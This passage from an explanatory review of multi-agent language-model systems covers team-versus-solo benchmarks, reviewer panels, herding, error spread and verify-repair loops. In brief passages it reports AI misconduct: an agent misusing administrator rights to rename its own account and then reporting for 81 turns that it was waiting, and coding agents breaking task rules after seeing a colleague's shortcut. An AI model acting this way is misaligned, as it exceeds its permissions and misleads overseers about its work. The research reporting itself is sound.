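The paper reports these results as relative changes, so the rise from 34.9% to 63.1% in finance appears as +80.8%, and the fall from 56.8% to 17.0% in PlanCraft appears as −70.0%. The average change over all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%, but hardly any of the individual results were close to that average.

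Records of the runs explain the two extremes. To make a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the wall. In the team, the orchestrator gave the recipe to one worker, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. The lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory, so the first two jobs were unnecessary, and the messages about them used up part of the budget. In finance, a single agent searched the news, then company filings, and ran out of steps before it had gone far into either. A team could assign the news, the filings and the company's operations to separate workers, and the extra workers found evidence that the single agent had not read.

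The results for software repair and the command line are much less certain than the others, because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks. Each task accounts for five percentage points, and the 95% interval for a typical score extends about 20 points either way, so the difference between 34.4% and 35.0% on Terminal-Bench is too small to show that either configuration is better.

It is also unclear how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues report a coordination overhead of 58% for isolated workers, 263% for debate, 285% for an orchestrator and 515% for a hybrid, and at one point they describe these figures as extra tokens. But the figures exactly match the increases in turns over a single agent. For example, a single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a hybrid took 44.3, which is 515% more. They also state that all designs used about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. If so, a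 hybrid had about 108 tokens per turn and a single agent had 667, which would leave the hybrid's agents little room to reason. Yet they also report five times as many successes per token for the single agent as for the hybrid, at nearly the same success rate, which is possible only if the hybrid used about five times as many tokens.

### The 45% threshold

The paper's best-known piece of advice is that a team stops paying off once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. It comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all the results. With every quantity on a standardised scale, the fitted effect of adding agents is

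0.040 − 0.236 × (success rate of one agent).

This reaches zero at 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of roughly 45%. The formula predicts that adding agents improves performance below that rate and reduces it above.

Such a pattern may arise because an agent that already solves most tasks leaves a team few errors to fix and many right answers to spoil, as in the break-even calculation for revision. Results on the two small benchmarks also fit the pattern. The best of the four teams beat the single agent in all nine cases where the single agent scored below 45%, but in only one of the nine where it scored 45% or higher.

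But the best of four noisy team scores will often beat the solo score by luck. A model that did badly by chance in its 20 solo tasks will also tend to look better in any other run, with or without teammates. Some of the gains are too large to be explained by chance. GPT-5 nano solved one of 20 software tasks alone and between five and seven in each of the four teams.

The statistical support is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The interaction that produces the threshold has a p-value of 0.004 if all 260 configurations count as separate evidence. But results on the same benchmark resemble each other, and adjusting for this raises the p-value to 0.105, above the usual limit of 0.05. The paper calls the saturation effect its most robust finding because the single agent's success rate remains significant after the same adjustment. That result only means that teams do better on tasks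 where a single agent also does better, which is a different claim from the threshold. WorkBench is also an exception to the threshold, since debate helped there although a single agent solved 62.9%.

Kim and colleagues also report that their formula correctly predicts the best design for 87% of the configurations that weren't used to fit it. When they tried it on three newer models doing web research, it predicted that the hybrid design would be best for all three, and was wrong each time. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, Gemini 3 Pro went from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. The two Gemini models gained far more than the older models had on average. The threshold is therefore a reasonable basis for testing a single agent first, but not for ruling out a team.

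### What "17.2 times the errors" means

This study is often cited as showing that isolated agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that an orchestrator limits this to 4.4 times. These figures can't be ratios of wrong-answer rates, because a single agent failed 53.4% of the time on the paper's reported averages. Even a team that failed every task would have less than twice that error rate.

The figures are estimates from an analysis of tokens in the records of the runs, and the paper defines them as the extra computation that coordination failures cause. Isolated workers don't coordinate, so it is unclear how the definition applies to them. The paper puts the task failure rate of teams at about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent, but its average success rates give ratios of 1.18 for isolated workers, 1.01 for an orchestrator and 0.98 for debate.

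Trace-level amplification also did not significantly predict success by itself in the regression (p = 0.658). It did interact with the single agent's success rate, so it may matter more on tasks that one agent does well. The evidence is weak either way, because each design has one amplification value for all six benchmarks, and any other difference between the designs could produce the same pattern.

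The isolated workers' outputs went into one combined text without a vote, so a wrong answer from one worker stayed in the result even if the other two were right. Self-consistency would have discarded that answer, so the isolated workers' poor results are not evidence against voting.

### How teams fail

Cemri and colleagues produced the standard list of team failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). People read records of failed runs from several popular frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types. Their labels agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

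The failure types fall into three groups. Some come from the design of the system, such as an agent that ignores its role, repeats finished steps or doesn't stop when it should. Others arise between agents, when one withholds a fact that another needs, ignores what it has received, or guesses instead of asking. The rest are failures of verification, where the system stops too early, doesn't check its result or checks the wrong thing. In one example, a team of agents acting as programmers wrote a chess game, and the reviewing agent confirmed that the code compiled but didn't test whether the game followed the rules of chess.

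A stronger model might avoid many of these mistakes, but it still couldn't use facts it never received. Wang and colleagues found that agents rarely acted on evidence of an error, which suggests that giving an agent the facts isn't enough to make it use them.

Kim and colleagues used a related scheme and found that an orchestrator helped most with forgotten context. The rate of errors in which an agent overlooked something already established was 15.8% to 25.2% with one agent and 8.3% with an orchestrator. The rate of arithmetic drifting from the right value fell less, from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3%. Using several agents also introduced new failures, in which agents misread messages or clashed over who was doing what. The rate of these failures was 1.8% with an orchestrator, 3.2% in debate and 12.4% in hybrids, which had the most channels to manage.

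Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction for newer models. Agents work together efficiently when one can use another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but they struggle when they have to work as long-lived peers without a hierarchy. A Chinese account of the same research, *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), adds that most groups struggled when each agent held only part of the relevant information. The best accuracy was about 85%, lower than that of a single agent with all the information.

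### Fifty reviewers with the same evidence

More reviewers add little when they are all given the same information. *Beyond QASecClaw* (Al Mamun, Islam and Ameen, 2026) tested this on warnings from a program that scans Java code for faults. The reviewers decided whether each warning pointed to a real defect or could be cleared. Clearing a real defect is the more serious mistake, since nobody is likely to look at it again.

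Each reviewer was a fresh call to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model from 2024, with its own role, such as tracing data or questioning assumptions. The reviewers exchanged no messages, and a strict majority vote decided the outcome. Four of the eight warnings were real defects. The prompt included the result from JBMC, a verification tool that had found a failing input for each defective program.

In three runs, a single reviewer cleared 11 of 12 real defects despite seeing this evidence, and so did a panel of five. Going from one reviewer to fifty raised token use 49-fold, from about 26,000 to 1.28 million, yet most of the fifty-reviewer runs still cleared all four defects. The runs that cleared fewer did so because the panel failed to reach a majority, not because it recognised a defect. Condorcet's jury theorem predicts that adding reviewers does not help when each is usually wrong.

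A fixed rule that allowed a clearance only if JBMC had proved that exact code safe worked much better. It removed every unsafe clearance without blocking a sound one. The reviewers contributed nothing to this result, because JBMC alone decided all eight cases correctly.

No such proof was available for a larger set of 100 real vulnerabilities and 60 harmless cases. Over two runs, a single reviewer wrongly cleared 33 and 36 of the vulnerabilities, while a panel of five wrongly cleared 39 and 41 and left more cases undecided. A panel of ten cleared fewer, but it reviewed only 96 of the 160 cases, so the lower number isn't an improvement.

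Al Mamun and colleagues also tested whether models can use a verifier's output. On 32 tasks that asked whether a program could violate a stated condition, giving models the raw results from the verifier JBMC raised the average number of correct verdicts from 12.7 to 22.0, but wrong verdicts rose from one to seven. A program that had to reproduce each failure JBMC reported before accepting it got 26 right and none wrong, and left six open. It had an advantage because the model never saw the results of the reproduction step. In another test, the models rejected 70% to 100% of valid evidence that a program was faulty. Some of their explanations show that they rejected the evidence because the program was unsafe, even though that was what the evidence proved.

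The study doesn't show how a stronger model would do. Its budgets also differed, and larger panels had fewer tokens per reviewer. With fifty reviewers, each could read at most about 1,300 tokens and write about 160. Many of the fifty roles had little to do with the kind of fault under review. A team whose members could run different tools might have done better, because they would have had different evidence.

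### Searching in parallel

Teams of agents are better suited to looking for bugs than to judging a known warning. A vote on a warning requires most agents to agree, but a bug can be found by just one agent, so agents that search in different places find more bugs together. Their false alarms also add up, so a search needs a second step to filter them out.

Anthropic had 45 agents look for security bugs in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and could review each other's findings, and a separate agent judged whether each reported bug was new and real. According to 冷眸, the team found 266 bugs with about 27 million output tokens, while isolated agents running the same model, Mythos Preview, found 21 with about 6.5 million. The benefit of coordination was that the team's agents could choose where to look, which explains much of the difference. About half of the team's bugs were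 outside the directories that the isolated agents were told to search, and within those directories both methods needed a similar number of tokens per bug.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a commercial product in which several agents simultaneously examine a pull request, a proposed change to shared code. According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Code Review*, each agent looks for a different class of problem in the change and the surrounding code. A verification step then checks each suspected bug against what the code actually does. The system removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines. It never approves or blocks a change, leaving that decision to people.

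A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. Anthropic runs it on nearly all its own pull requests, and the share that receive substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Reviews found issues in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines. The system once flagged a one-line change that would have broken login on a live service, and the engineer said they would not have caught it. It also found an old bug, in code next to a change, that was silently wiping a store of encryption keys.

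Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This suggests that the verification step removes most false alarms, although an engineer who ignores a bad comment may never mark it. The figure doesn't count missed bugs, because they produce no finding to mark. If a month's pull requests contain 40 bugs and the system reports ten of them and nothing else, none of its findings are incorrect, but it has missed 30 bugs. A stricter verification step could lower the figure further while also discarding real bugs.

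To measure how many bugs a system misses, someone has to know about bugs it didn't report. A developer can plant bugs, wait for users to run into others, or run a separate search and compare the results. The experiment with 45 agents allows a rough comparison of this last kind. The team found 12 of the 21 bugs that the isolated agents found, so it missed nine, or 43%. The true share is probably higher, since a bug that one search finds is likely to be easier than average for the other to find. Anthropic hasn't published such a comparison for Code Review, or a comparison with a single agent at the same price, so we can't tell how much the team adds.

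### Advice to use fewer agents

Companies have often built teams with one agent per department. In Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), Diane Sarkis advises many of these companies to merge the agents into one. The typical system she describes has an agent that sorts requests, a fixed series of reasoning steps, a specialist for each subject and an orchestrator above them all. She writes that feedback on such designs is often that the model no longer needs most of this structure.

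Her alternative is a single agent that loads instructions and tools only when a task calls for them. For example, it loads a file on refunds when a customer asks for a refund. In Anthropic's comparisons at several companies, this frequently gave better results than a team of subagents or one enormous prompt, often at lower cost and with less delay. One company had about a dozen specialists in its customer service agent and struggled to make them sound like one brand.

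Cornelißen (2026), in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*, summarises Anthropic's reasons for advising against the uncontrolled spread of subagents. Details get lost because agents hand work to each other as summaries. Separate teams build overlapping agents and add rules to the shared prompt until the rules contradict each other. Each team tests its own part, and nobody measures the overall result. One customer measured a roughly twofold speedup after switching to a single agent. The customers are anonymous and Anthropic sells the models, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, but it agrees with what Kim and colleagues found on tasks with little to divide.

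Sarkis reserves subagents for three situations: when a single agent's work gets measurably worse because its context is too full, when several tasks can run in parallel and their working notes can be discarded, and when one agent struggles to choose among its tools or has conflicting instructions. She also says subagents do verification well. Garg (2026) makes a stronger claim about context in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, arguing that a subagent is valuable for what it keeps out of the orchestrator's context, not for its speed, though he bases this on one incident in his own work.

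A team can also save money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports that when Claude Fable 5 directed workers running the cheaper Sonnet 5 in web research, the team achieved 96% of Fable 5's solo performance at 46% of the cost. Kim and colleagues had found a large loss from a similar arrangement, in which GPT-5 directing GPT-5 nano scored 19%, 15 points below an all-GPT-5 team. The results may differ because the newer workers are good enough for the job. Neither result concerns checking, because the cheaper model does the work and neither design requires a review of it.

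Sometimes agents can't be merged because they work for different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated groups whose members shared a budget or placed a joint food order. In all four of their environments, the group did worse when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Some failed food orders succeeded when they were run again, and more succeeded when the agents couldn't order until they had read their messages.

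## How checks can reinforce a system's own errors

Error reinforcement occurs when a system's checks don't just overlook its mistake but make it more entrenched, more trusted or more widespread. A check can do this by producing arguments for a wrong answer, recording it as approved, or passing it to agents that would otherwise have found the right one.

### Missed, accumulated and reinforced errors

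Suppose a model misreads a lease and reports a notice period of three months instead of two. If a reviewing agent overlooks the mistake, the error is missed but no worse than before. If the model then also miscalculates the rent, errors are accumulating, but no check caused the new one. The notice-period error is reinforced if the reviewer reads the model's explanation and agrees, and the scaffold saves a note that two agents have confirmed the three-month period, because later agents then have a reason not to open the lease.

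Comparing the system with and without the check can show whether the check missed an error or reinforced it. If the check only missed the error, both versions are equally wrong, but if it reinforced the error, the checked version gives more wrong answers or is more confident in the same ones.

### Building on an earlier mistake

A model that has committed to a wrong answer may make further false claims to justify it, even claims it can identify as false when asked about them separately. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) describes this effect, which Muru Zhang and colleagues called hallucination snowballing. A scaffold that asks a model to defend its answer may therefore get a longer and more convincing version of the same mistake.

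Agents can also get stuck this way. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent used its administrator rights to rename its own account "Alex Turner" instead of finding Alex in the company chat, then sent the question to someone else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply. Two of its own observations contained evidence of the mistake, but it never checked.

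In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, errors entered a median of 18% of the way through and became visible a median of 67% of the run later. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the faulty information.

The obvious remedy is to start a new copy of the model without the earlier attempt in its context, but the evidence for this is mixed. As described earlier, deleting the conversation history helped some small models stop repeating a failed draft, but raised their final success rate much less. Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent to its state before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. These figures are judgments by the model that annotated the runs, and nobody reran the agents to test them.

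### Judges that favour model-written text

A model used as a judge may favor text that resembles its own. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites research by Li and colleagues (2025) in which language models rated papers written by language models above those written by people. Laurito and colleagues (2025) found a similar preference among descriptions of the same items. Differences between the items can't explain that result, but the model-written descriptions may have been clearer.

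The preference is harder to find in practice. According to the same paper, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) examined real peer reviews and found that AI-assisted reviews seemed lenient towards AI-assisted papers, but the difference disappeared once they accounted for the papers' quality. These studies also concern model-written text in general, so they are weaker evidence about how a model judges its own output.

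The harm from such a preference depends on how the judge is used. If every candidate comes from the same model, the preference should raise all their scores by a similar amount and barely affect the ranking. But if the judge accepts any answer above a fixed score, more wrong answers will pass. The preference is most dangerous when the judge compares a model's answer with a person's correction, because it favours the model's mistake. A developer can reduce the risk by using the model's own known errors to set the passing score, or by using a check that doesn't depend on wording, such as running the code.

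### Reviewers who see other opinions first

A reviewer that reads an answer before forming its own view may be anchored by it, meaning its judgment stays close to what it saw first. This may have happened to Kaddour and colleagues' agents, which predicted success no better after reading a finished code fix than before. Other reviewers' opinions can also anchor a reviewer.

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) tested how models revise their answers after seeing those of several peers. Compared with a baseline in which the peers disagreed, models abandoned right answers much more often when the peers were all wrong. When the peers were all right, corrections increased far less. Telling the models to reason step by step, or to reflect before revising, did not reliably prevent the harmful changes while keeping the useful ones. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously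 conform to the majority opinion*, reports a similar result on a simple visual test, which models passed alone but failed once a majority gave the wrong answer. Because the majorities in these experiments were planted, the results don't show how often a real panel would mislead a model.

In December 2026, Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* reported that nine AI systems acting as adjudicators had unanimously recommended accepting a research paper that a conference had rejected, after reading reviews written by other AI systems. When they read the original human reviews instead, most agreed with the conference.

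In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Mueller, Yuxiang Wei and others (2026) had up to eight models from different developers review 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025. The researchers then followed the reviews through the authors' rebuttal, a discussion among reviewers and a final decision, and compared each stage with what people had done.

One model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another person's did. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. Their combined reviews missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. After the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together, which made the panel look more certain, but they moved no closer to the human ratings.

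All nine adjudicators disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human ones. Some of that gap is expected, because the conference based its decisions on those same human reviews. The conference may also have been wrong about some papers, and the main count of missed weaknesses does not credit the models for problems that only they found. The convergence during discussion is stronger evidence of anchoring, because it was measured in the same reviewers before and after they saw other opinions.

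Human reviews may be losing independence as well. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that reviews of the same paper now overlap more in their criticisms, even when a detector flags none of them as AI-written. When two reviewers raise the same objection, their agreement is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than it used to be.

A scaffold can reduce anchoring by hiding the first answer and having each reviewer solve the problem or record a verdict before any discussion. Chen, Ye and colleagues' results with hidden first answers, described earlier, give this some support. But this method can't remove errors that the reviewers already share. Mueller's team tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

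### Agreement that adds no evidence

Agents that see one another's answers can all agree on the basis of very little evidence. Suppose agents answer a yes-or-no question in turn, and each one's own evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time. The first agent follows its evidence, and so does the second, even if the two conflict. If the first two agree, their answers outweigh the third agent's own evidence, so it sensibly gives the same answer, as does every later agent. Economists described this in 1992 as an information cascade.

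If the opening pair disagree, the next pair are in the same position as they were. The group therefore settles on whichever answer first leads by two votes. By the formula for a lead of k votes given earlier, that answer is right with probability

0.7^2 / (0.7^2 + 0.3^2),

or about 84.5%, however many agents follow. If 101 agents had answered without seeing one another's votes, their majority would have been right more than 99.99% of the time. Someone who sees 101 matching answers may count 101 pieces of evidence when only two agents' evidence produced the result.

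*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models follow the crowd. The researchers adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs with or without seeing how popular each one was. Each agent saw the titles of 48 songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents saw no information about popularity. Others saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song, and in some groups the most popular songs were also listed first. The experiment used 13 models and 168,480 agents, and each group used a single model.

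Hashemi and colleagues measured how far popularity information moved a group from its independent choices by

Σ p × ln(p/q), summed over all songs,

where p is a song's share of recommendations when agents could see the counts and q is its share when they couldn't. On average this was about nine times as large for the models as for people when only counts were visible, and four times as large when the list was also in order of popularity. Models without reasoning moved 2.4 and 3.2 times as far as reasoning models in the two conditions. With the ordered list, GPT-5 was close to the human level, while the small Gemma 3 4B moved more than eight times as far.

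The models' groups also had trouble recovering from a poor start. In 15 of 16 human groups, later choices matched the songs' independent appeal better than early ones did. The models' groups did not improve consistently, and with the ordered list their average change was close to zero. In that condition, for all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did.

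A song recommendation has no right answer, so this experiment doesn't show that herding made the agents less accurate. The comparison with people is also loose, because the people listened to different songs and could sample as many as they liked. But a reviewer that sees "seven agents have approved this" is in much the same position as an agent that sees a song's count.

Group size can matter too. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes an experiment that paired agents at random and rewarded them for choosing the same word. Some groups settled on a word their members would have avoided on their own. Larger groups were more predictable, but the size at which one word reliably won ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, so a test with a few agents may be of little use for predicting how a larger system behaves.

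Other evidence suggests that discussion can help when there is a right answer. Zou (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied more than 10,000 groups of agents that exchanged messages and revised their opinions. On maths questions, the exchange made the groups more accurate, and agents with the right answer had the strongest influence. A likely reason is that a maths solution, unlike a vote count, contains steps that other agents can check.

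This suggests that agents should exchange their evidence but not see the tally until each has made a judgment. Telling them to be more sceptical is a cruder remedy. According to 冷眸's account of Anthropic's experiments, more scepticism suppressed correct dissent, while more openness made agents easier to manipulate.

### Repairing every answer in every round

Repeating a check can lower accuracy even when the verifier is right more often than wrong. Suppose a verifier flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, and a repair step fixes 30% of the wrong answers it receives and spoils half of the right ones. In each round, 18% of wrong answers become right and 10% of right answers become wrong. If the scaffold re-checks every answer in every round, an accuracy of a becomes

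0.9a + 0.18(1 − a) = 0.18 + 0.72a.

Accuracy stops changing at 0.18/0.28, or about 64%, which is the break-even accuracy for a single revision at these rates. Each round removes 28% of the remaining distance to that point, so after t rounds a system that started at 80% has an accuracy of

0.643 + 0.157 × 0.72^t.

It falls to 75.6% after one round, 72.4% after two and 67.3% after five. A system that started at 50% would improve to 61.5% after five rounds.

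Most of the damage comes from re-checking answers that have already passed. If the scaffold delivered each answer as soon as the verifier accepted it, final accuracy with the same verifier and repair step would be about 79.4%, still slightly below the 80% it would reach without any checks.

The verifier's acceptance rate may not reveal the decline. In this example it starts at 72%, because the verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If those two rates stay the same, acceptance falls along with accuracy. But the repair step revises answers to address the verifier's objections, so it may produce wrong answers that the verifier is more likely to accept. If accuracy fell to 67% and the verifier accepted 70% of wrong answers and still 80% of right ones, its acceptance rate would rise to about 77%.

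Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, show this happening with a school maths problem. The model's first answer, $75, was right, but only four of eight verifier calls accepted it. The researchers had altered the repair step's copy of the problem so that a charge applied every 17 minutes instead of every 10. The repair step produced a wrong answer, $40, and six of eight verifier calls accepted it.

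Their stopping rule, VRR-Stop, estimates the probability b that the current answer is right. It starts from the model's usual accuracy and updates the odds after each verifier call. As in the earlier single-verifier calculation, an acceptance multiplies the odds by t/f, where t and f are the shares of right and wrong answers that the verifier accepts. A rejection multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f). The scaffold repairs the answer if b is below r/(r + h), the break-even point for a single revision, and otherwise delivers it. Estimating the recovery rate r and the harm rate h takes up to 300 labelled examples of answers before and after repair.

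In the altered problems, 70% of Qwen2.5-3B's first answers were right, and its verifier accepted 82.3% of right answers and 36.4% of wrong ones. Repair fixed 32.0% of wrong answers and spoiled 78.6% of right ones, so the scaffold should order a repair only when b is below 29%. With these rates, b is about 75% after five acceptances out of eight, and the scaffold should deliver the answer. After four, b is 27%, so the rule would still have ordered a repair of the $75 answer. The calculation also treats the eight votes as independent, which repeated calls to one model rarely are, so b will often be too close to zero or one.

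The table shows the share of final answers that were correct in three of the settings that Wu and colleagues tested on GSM8K. VRR-Guard is their fallback for when the verifier's votes are too unreliable to estimate b. It keeps the earlier answer unless a new one gets at least five more votes out of eight.

| Model and problem given to the repair step | Break-even accuracy | No repair | Five repairs | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
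|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, original problem | 95% | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, altered problem | 29% | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, altered problem | 5% | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

When the repair step worked from the original problem, it rarely did harm, and five rounds gave the best result. When it worked from the altered problem, VRR-Stop avoided the collapse, but its 2.2-point advantage over no repair could be due to chance. VRR-Stop failed with Llama-3-8B because that verifier accepted 39% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones, so its votes barely distinguished between them. These are small models from 2024 or earlier, and repairing from a corrupted problem is an extreme case, though it could happen in practice if an agent passes on a faulty summary of the task.

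The altered problem also shows that the simple formula can overestimate accuracy. If the rates had stayed the same, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy would have levelled off at 29%, but it fell to 11.6%. Perhaps the answers still wrong after one repair were harder to fix.

Limiting the number of rounds is the most common safeguard, but it would have helped little here because a single repair cut accuracy from 70.0% to 24.6%. With the original problem, a low limit would have reduced the gain. Developers should therefore test on labelled examples whether one repair helps before choosing how many to allow.

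### How one false claim spreads through a team

A mistake in a team of agents can spread to agents that never worked on the part where it arose. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a single false claim in teams of agents and recorded how many agents adopted it. They counted an agent as adopting the claim if its output repeated or relied on it, but not if the output mentioned the claim only to reject it. They define false consensus as the share of agents adopting the claim staying above a set level for several rounds.

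They model the spread much like an infection. In each round, every agent whose output contains the claim has a probability β of passing it to each agent that reads that output. An agent that reads m such outputs therefore adopts the claim with probability

1 − (1 − β)^m.

An agent that has adopted the claim drops it with probability δ per round. Each agent's output goes to m others, and each recipient adopts the claim with probability β per round. While few agents have adopted the claim, each adopter therefore adds about βm new adopters per round, and the claim spreads if βm is greater than δ.

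In teams whose agents exchanged messages as peers, the best-fitting β was 0.37, so an agent that read the claim once had a 37% chance of adopting it. An agent that read it from three others had a 75% chance. The three copies came from one planted error, but they had the same effect as three separate confirmations. The fitted δ was between zero and 2.5% in every type of team, so agents almost never dropped the claim.

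By the end, the claim had reached 98% of agents in the peer teams and 100% in teams where all messages went through one central agent. In teams arranged in layers, it reached 92%, or 82% if agents in the same layer could also talk to each other. These figures measure how far an error spreads once it enters a team, not how often errors enter.

Storing a claim can spread it further, because an agent that reads it later sees the conclusion without the doubts or reasoning behind it. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) reports an experiment by Sumer Vaid in which 94% of coding agents broke the task's rules after seeing a colleague's accepted shortcut, compared with 4% when the shared records contained only legitimate work.

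The remedy with the best evidence is to track where each claim came from. Xie and colleagues added a layer to the messaging system that traces claims from message to message and intervenes when an error starts to spread. It kept the planted claim from prevailing in at least 89% of runs, without changing how the team was organised. The final answer in those runs could still be wrong, since agents can make other mistakes.

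A stored claim should also cite a source outside the team. If a note reads "two months' notice, clause 14", a later agent can check the lease. Adding "confirmed by the review agent" helps investigators trace a mistake, but it gives the next agent nothing to check the claim against. Wang and colleagues likewise recommend recording the source of stored facts and regularly comparing an agent's beliefs with its environment.

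### Corrections that arrive late

Finding a source takes time, and the team may have moved on before the correction arrives. Itkin shows that late corrections can make a group's errors grow. In a simplified version of his model, an agent's estimate has an error e, and in each round a verifier pushes the estimate back by a fraction k of the error it had d rounds earlier:

e(t + 1) = e(t) − k × e(t − d).

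Suppose the estimate has been 10 too high for several rounds and k is 0.8. With no delay, the error falls to 2, then 0.4. With a delay of two rounds, it goes from 10 to 2, −6, −14 and −15.6, because the verifier is still correcting the error from two rounds earlier. The error then swings up to 21.5.

The swings die out only if k is below

2 sin(π/(4d + 2)),

which is 1 for a delay of one round, 0.62 for two and 0.45 for three. The later a correction arrives, the gentler it has to be. Itkin's full model also includes agents that have verified evidence and pull their neighbours towards the truth, which can raise the limit when the delay is two rounds or more.

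The evidence from actual language models is weaker. In debates about numerical estimates, where an external program computed the corrections, five of six language models made more variable errors when the delay was longer. Itkin describes that analysis as exploratory. A separate test with 400 factual questions was inconclusive, largely because the agents often declined to answer. The delay model may apply better to forecasts and budgets than to facts, because an estimate can overshoot and a yes-or-no answer can't. A scaffold can avoid the problem by holding a claim back until the verifier has finished, but any work that depends on the claim then has to wait.

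## What extra passes cost in money and time

A check adds computation and waiting time, but not always in proportion. Ten samples generated in parallel use ten times the computation of one but take only slightly longer, whereas rounds of revision or review increase both. Much of the cost of running an agent comes from reprocessing text the model has already read, so a check added late in a long run can cost far more than the same check on a single answer.

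### Tokens and waiting time

Providers charge for each token a model reads and several times more for each token it writes. Suppose a prompt has P tokens, a reply has L tokens, and a call takes T seconds. A reviewer reads the prompt and the reply, writes v tokens and takes U seconds.

| Design | Tokens | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | P + L | T |
| N parallel samples | N(P + L) | Slowest of the N calls |
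| One answer and R revisions | (R + 1)(P + L) + L × R(R + 1)/2 | (R + 1)T |
| One answer and k reviews in turn | (k + 1)(P + L) + kv | T + kU |
| One answer and k reviews at once | (k + 1)(P + L) + kv | T + slowest review |
| Retrying until a reviewer accepts | (2(P + L) + v)/A | (T + U)/A |

In the third row, each revision re-reads the prompt and all earlier versions. In the last row, every attempt has the same probability A of acceptance. With a 2,000-token prompt, 500-token replies and ten-second calls, five parallel samples use 12,500 tokens and take a little over ten seconds. An answer followed by four revisions also takes five calls, but it uses 17,500 tokens and takes 50 seconds.

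In *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026), parallel sampling took less than 1.5 times as long as a single pass, however many samples it used, while the delay from repeated reflection grew roughly in proportion to the number of calls. *Do Not Waste Your Rollouts* (2026) reports that on problems from a 2024 maths competition, a vote over 128 samples took 366 seconds and self-refinement took 1,382 seconds.

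Refining answers in sequence is slower than voting, but it may be more accurate. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) tested five open models on three benchmarks and found that, with equal computation, sequential refinement beat voting in 95.6% of configurations.

Parallel samples are fast only if enough hardware is available to run them at the same time. When hardware is limited, a method that writes fewer tokens can finish sooner even if its calls run one after another. *CoRefine* (2026) revises answers according to the model's confidence, in 2.7 rounds on average. On one set of competition problems, it took 10.4 hours and scored 90.0%, while a vote over 20 samples took 11.9 hours and scored 90.6%.

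Rules that stop sampling early involve a similar trade-off. *MARS* (2026) points out that deciding after each sample whether to draw another can't shorten the wait if all the samples start together. A scaffold could instead start all nine samples of a vote together and cancel the unfinished ones when one answer has five votes. That would save some tokens without making the user wait for each sample in turn.

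### Why loops cost more than they seem

A model keeps no memory between calls, so an agent's scaffold normally sends the whole history again at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the first call reads 1,000, the second 2,000 and the twentieth 20,000. When n steps add s tokens each, the model reads

s × n(n + 1)/2

tokens in total. For 20 steps that is 210,000 tokens, although the history is only 20,000 tokens long.

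Checks at the end of a run are therefore expensive. Adding five steps, or 25% more, would increase the total number of tokens read by 55%, from 210,000 to 325,000. If a reviewer instead started with only the request and the finished work, totaling 2,000 tokens, it would read 25,000 tokens over those five steps rather than 115,000.

*How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026) recommends giving a code reviewer only the change and its specification, because a change is usually much shorter than the material an agent read to produce it. This reduces the cost of review, but the reviewer misses any evidence in the omitted history.

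### What prompt caching changes

Prompt caching lowers the price of re-reading text. If a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as a recent one, the provider reuses its earlier computation for that text. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, storing text for five minutes costs 25% more than reading it normally, and each use restarts the five minutes. Reading it back costs 10% of the normal price on most Claude models, 5% on Claude Opus 5.5 and 2.5% on Claude Fable 5.2.

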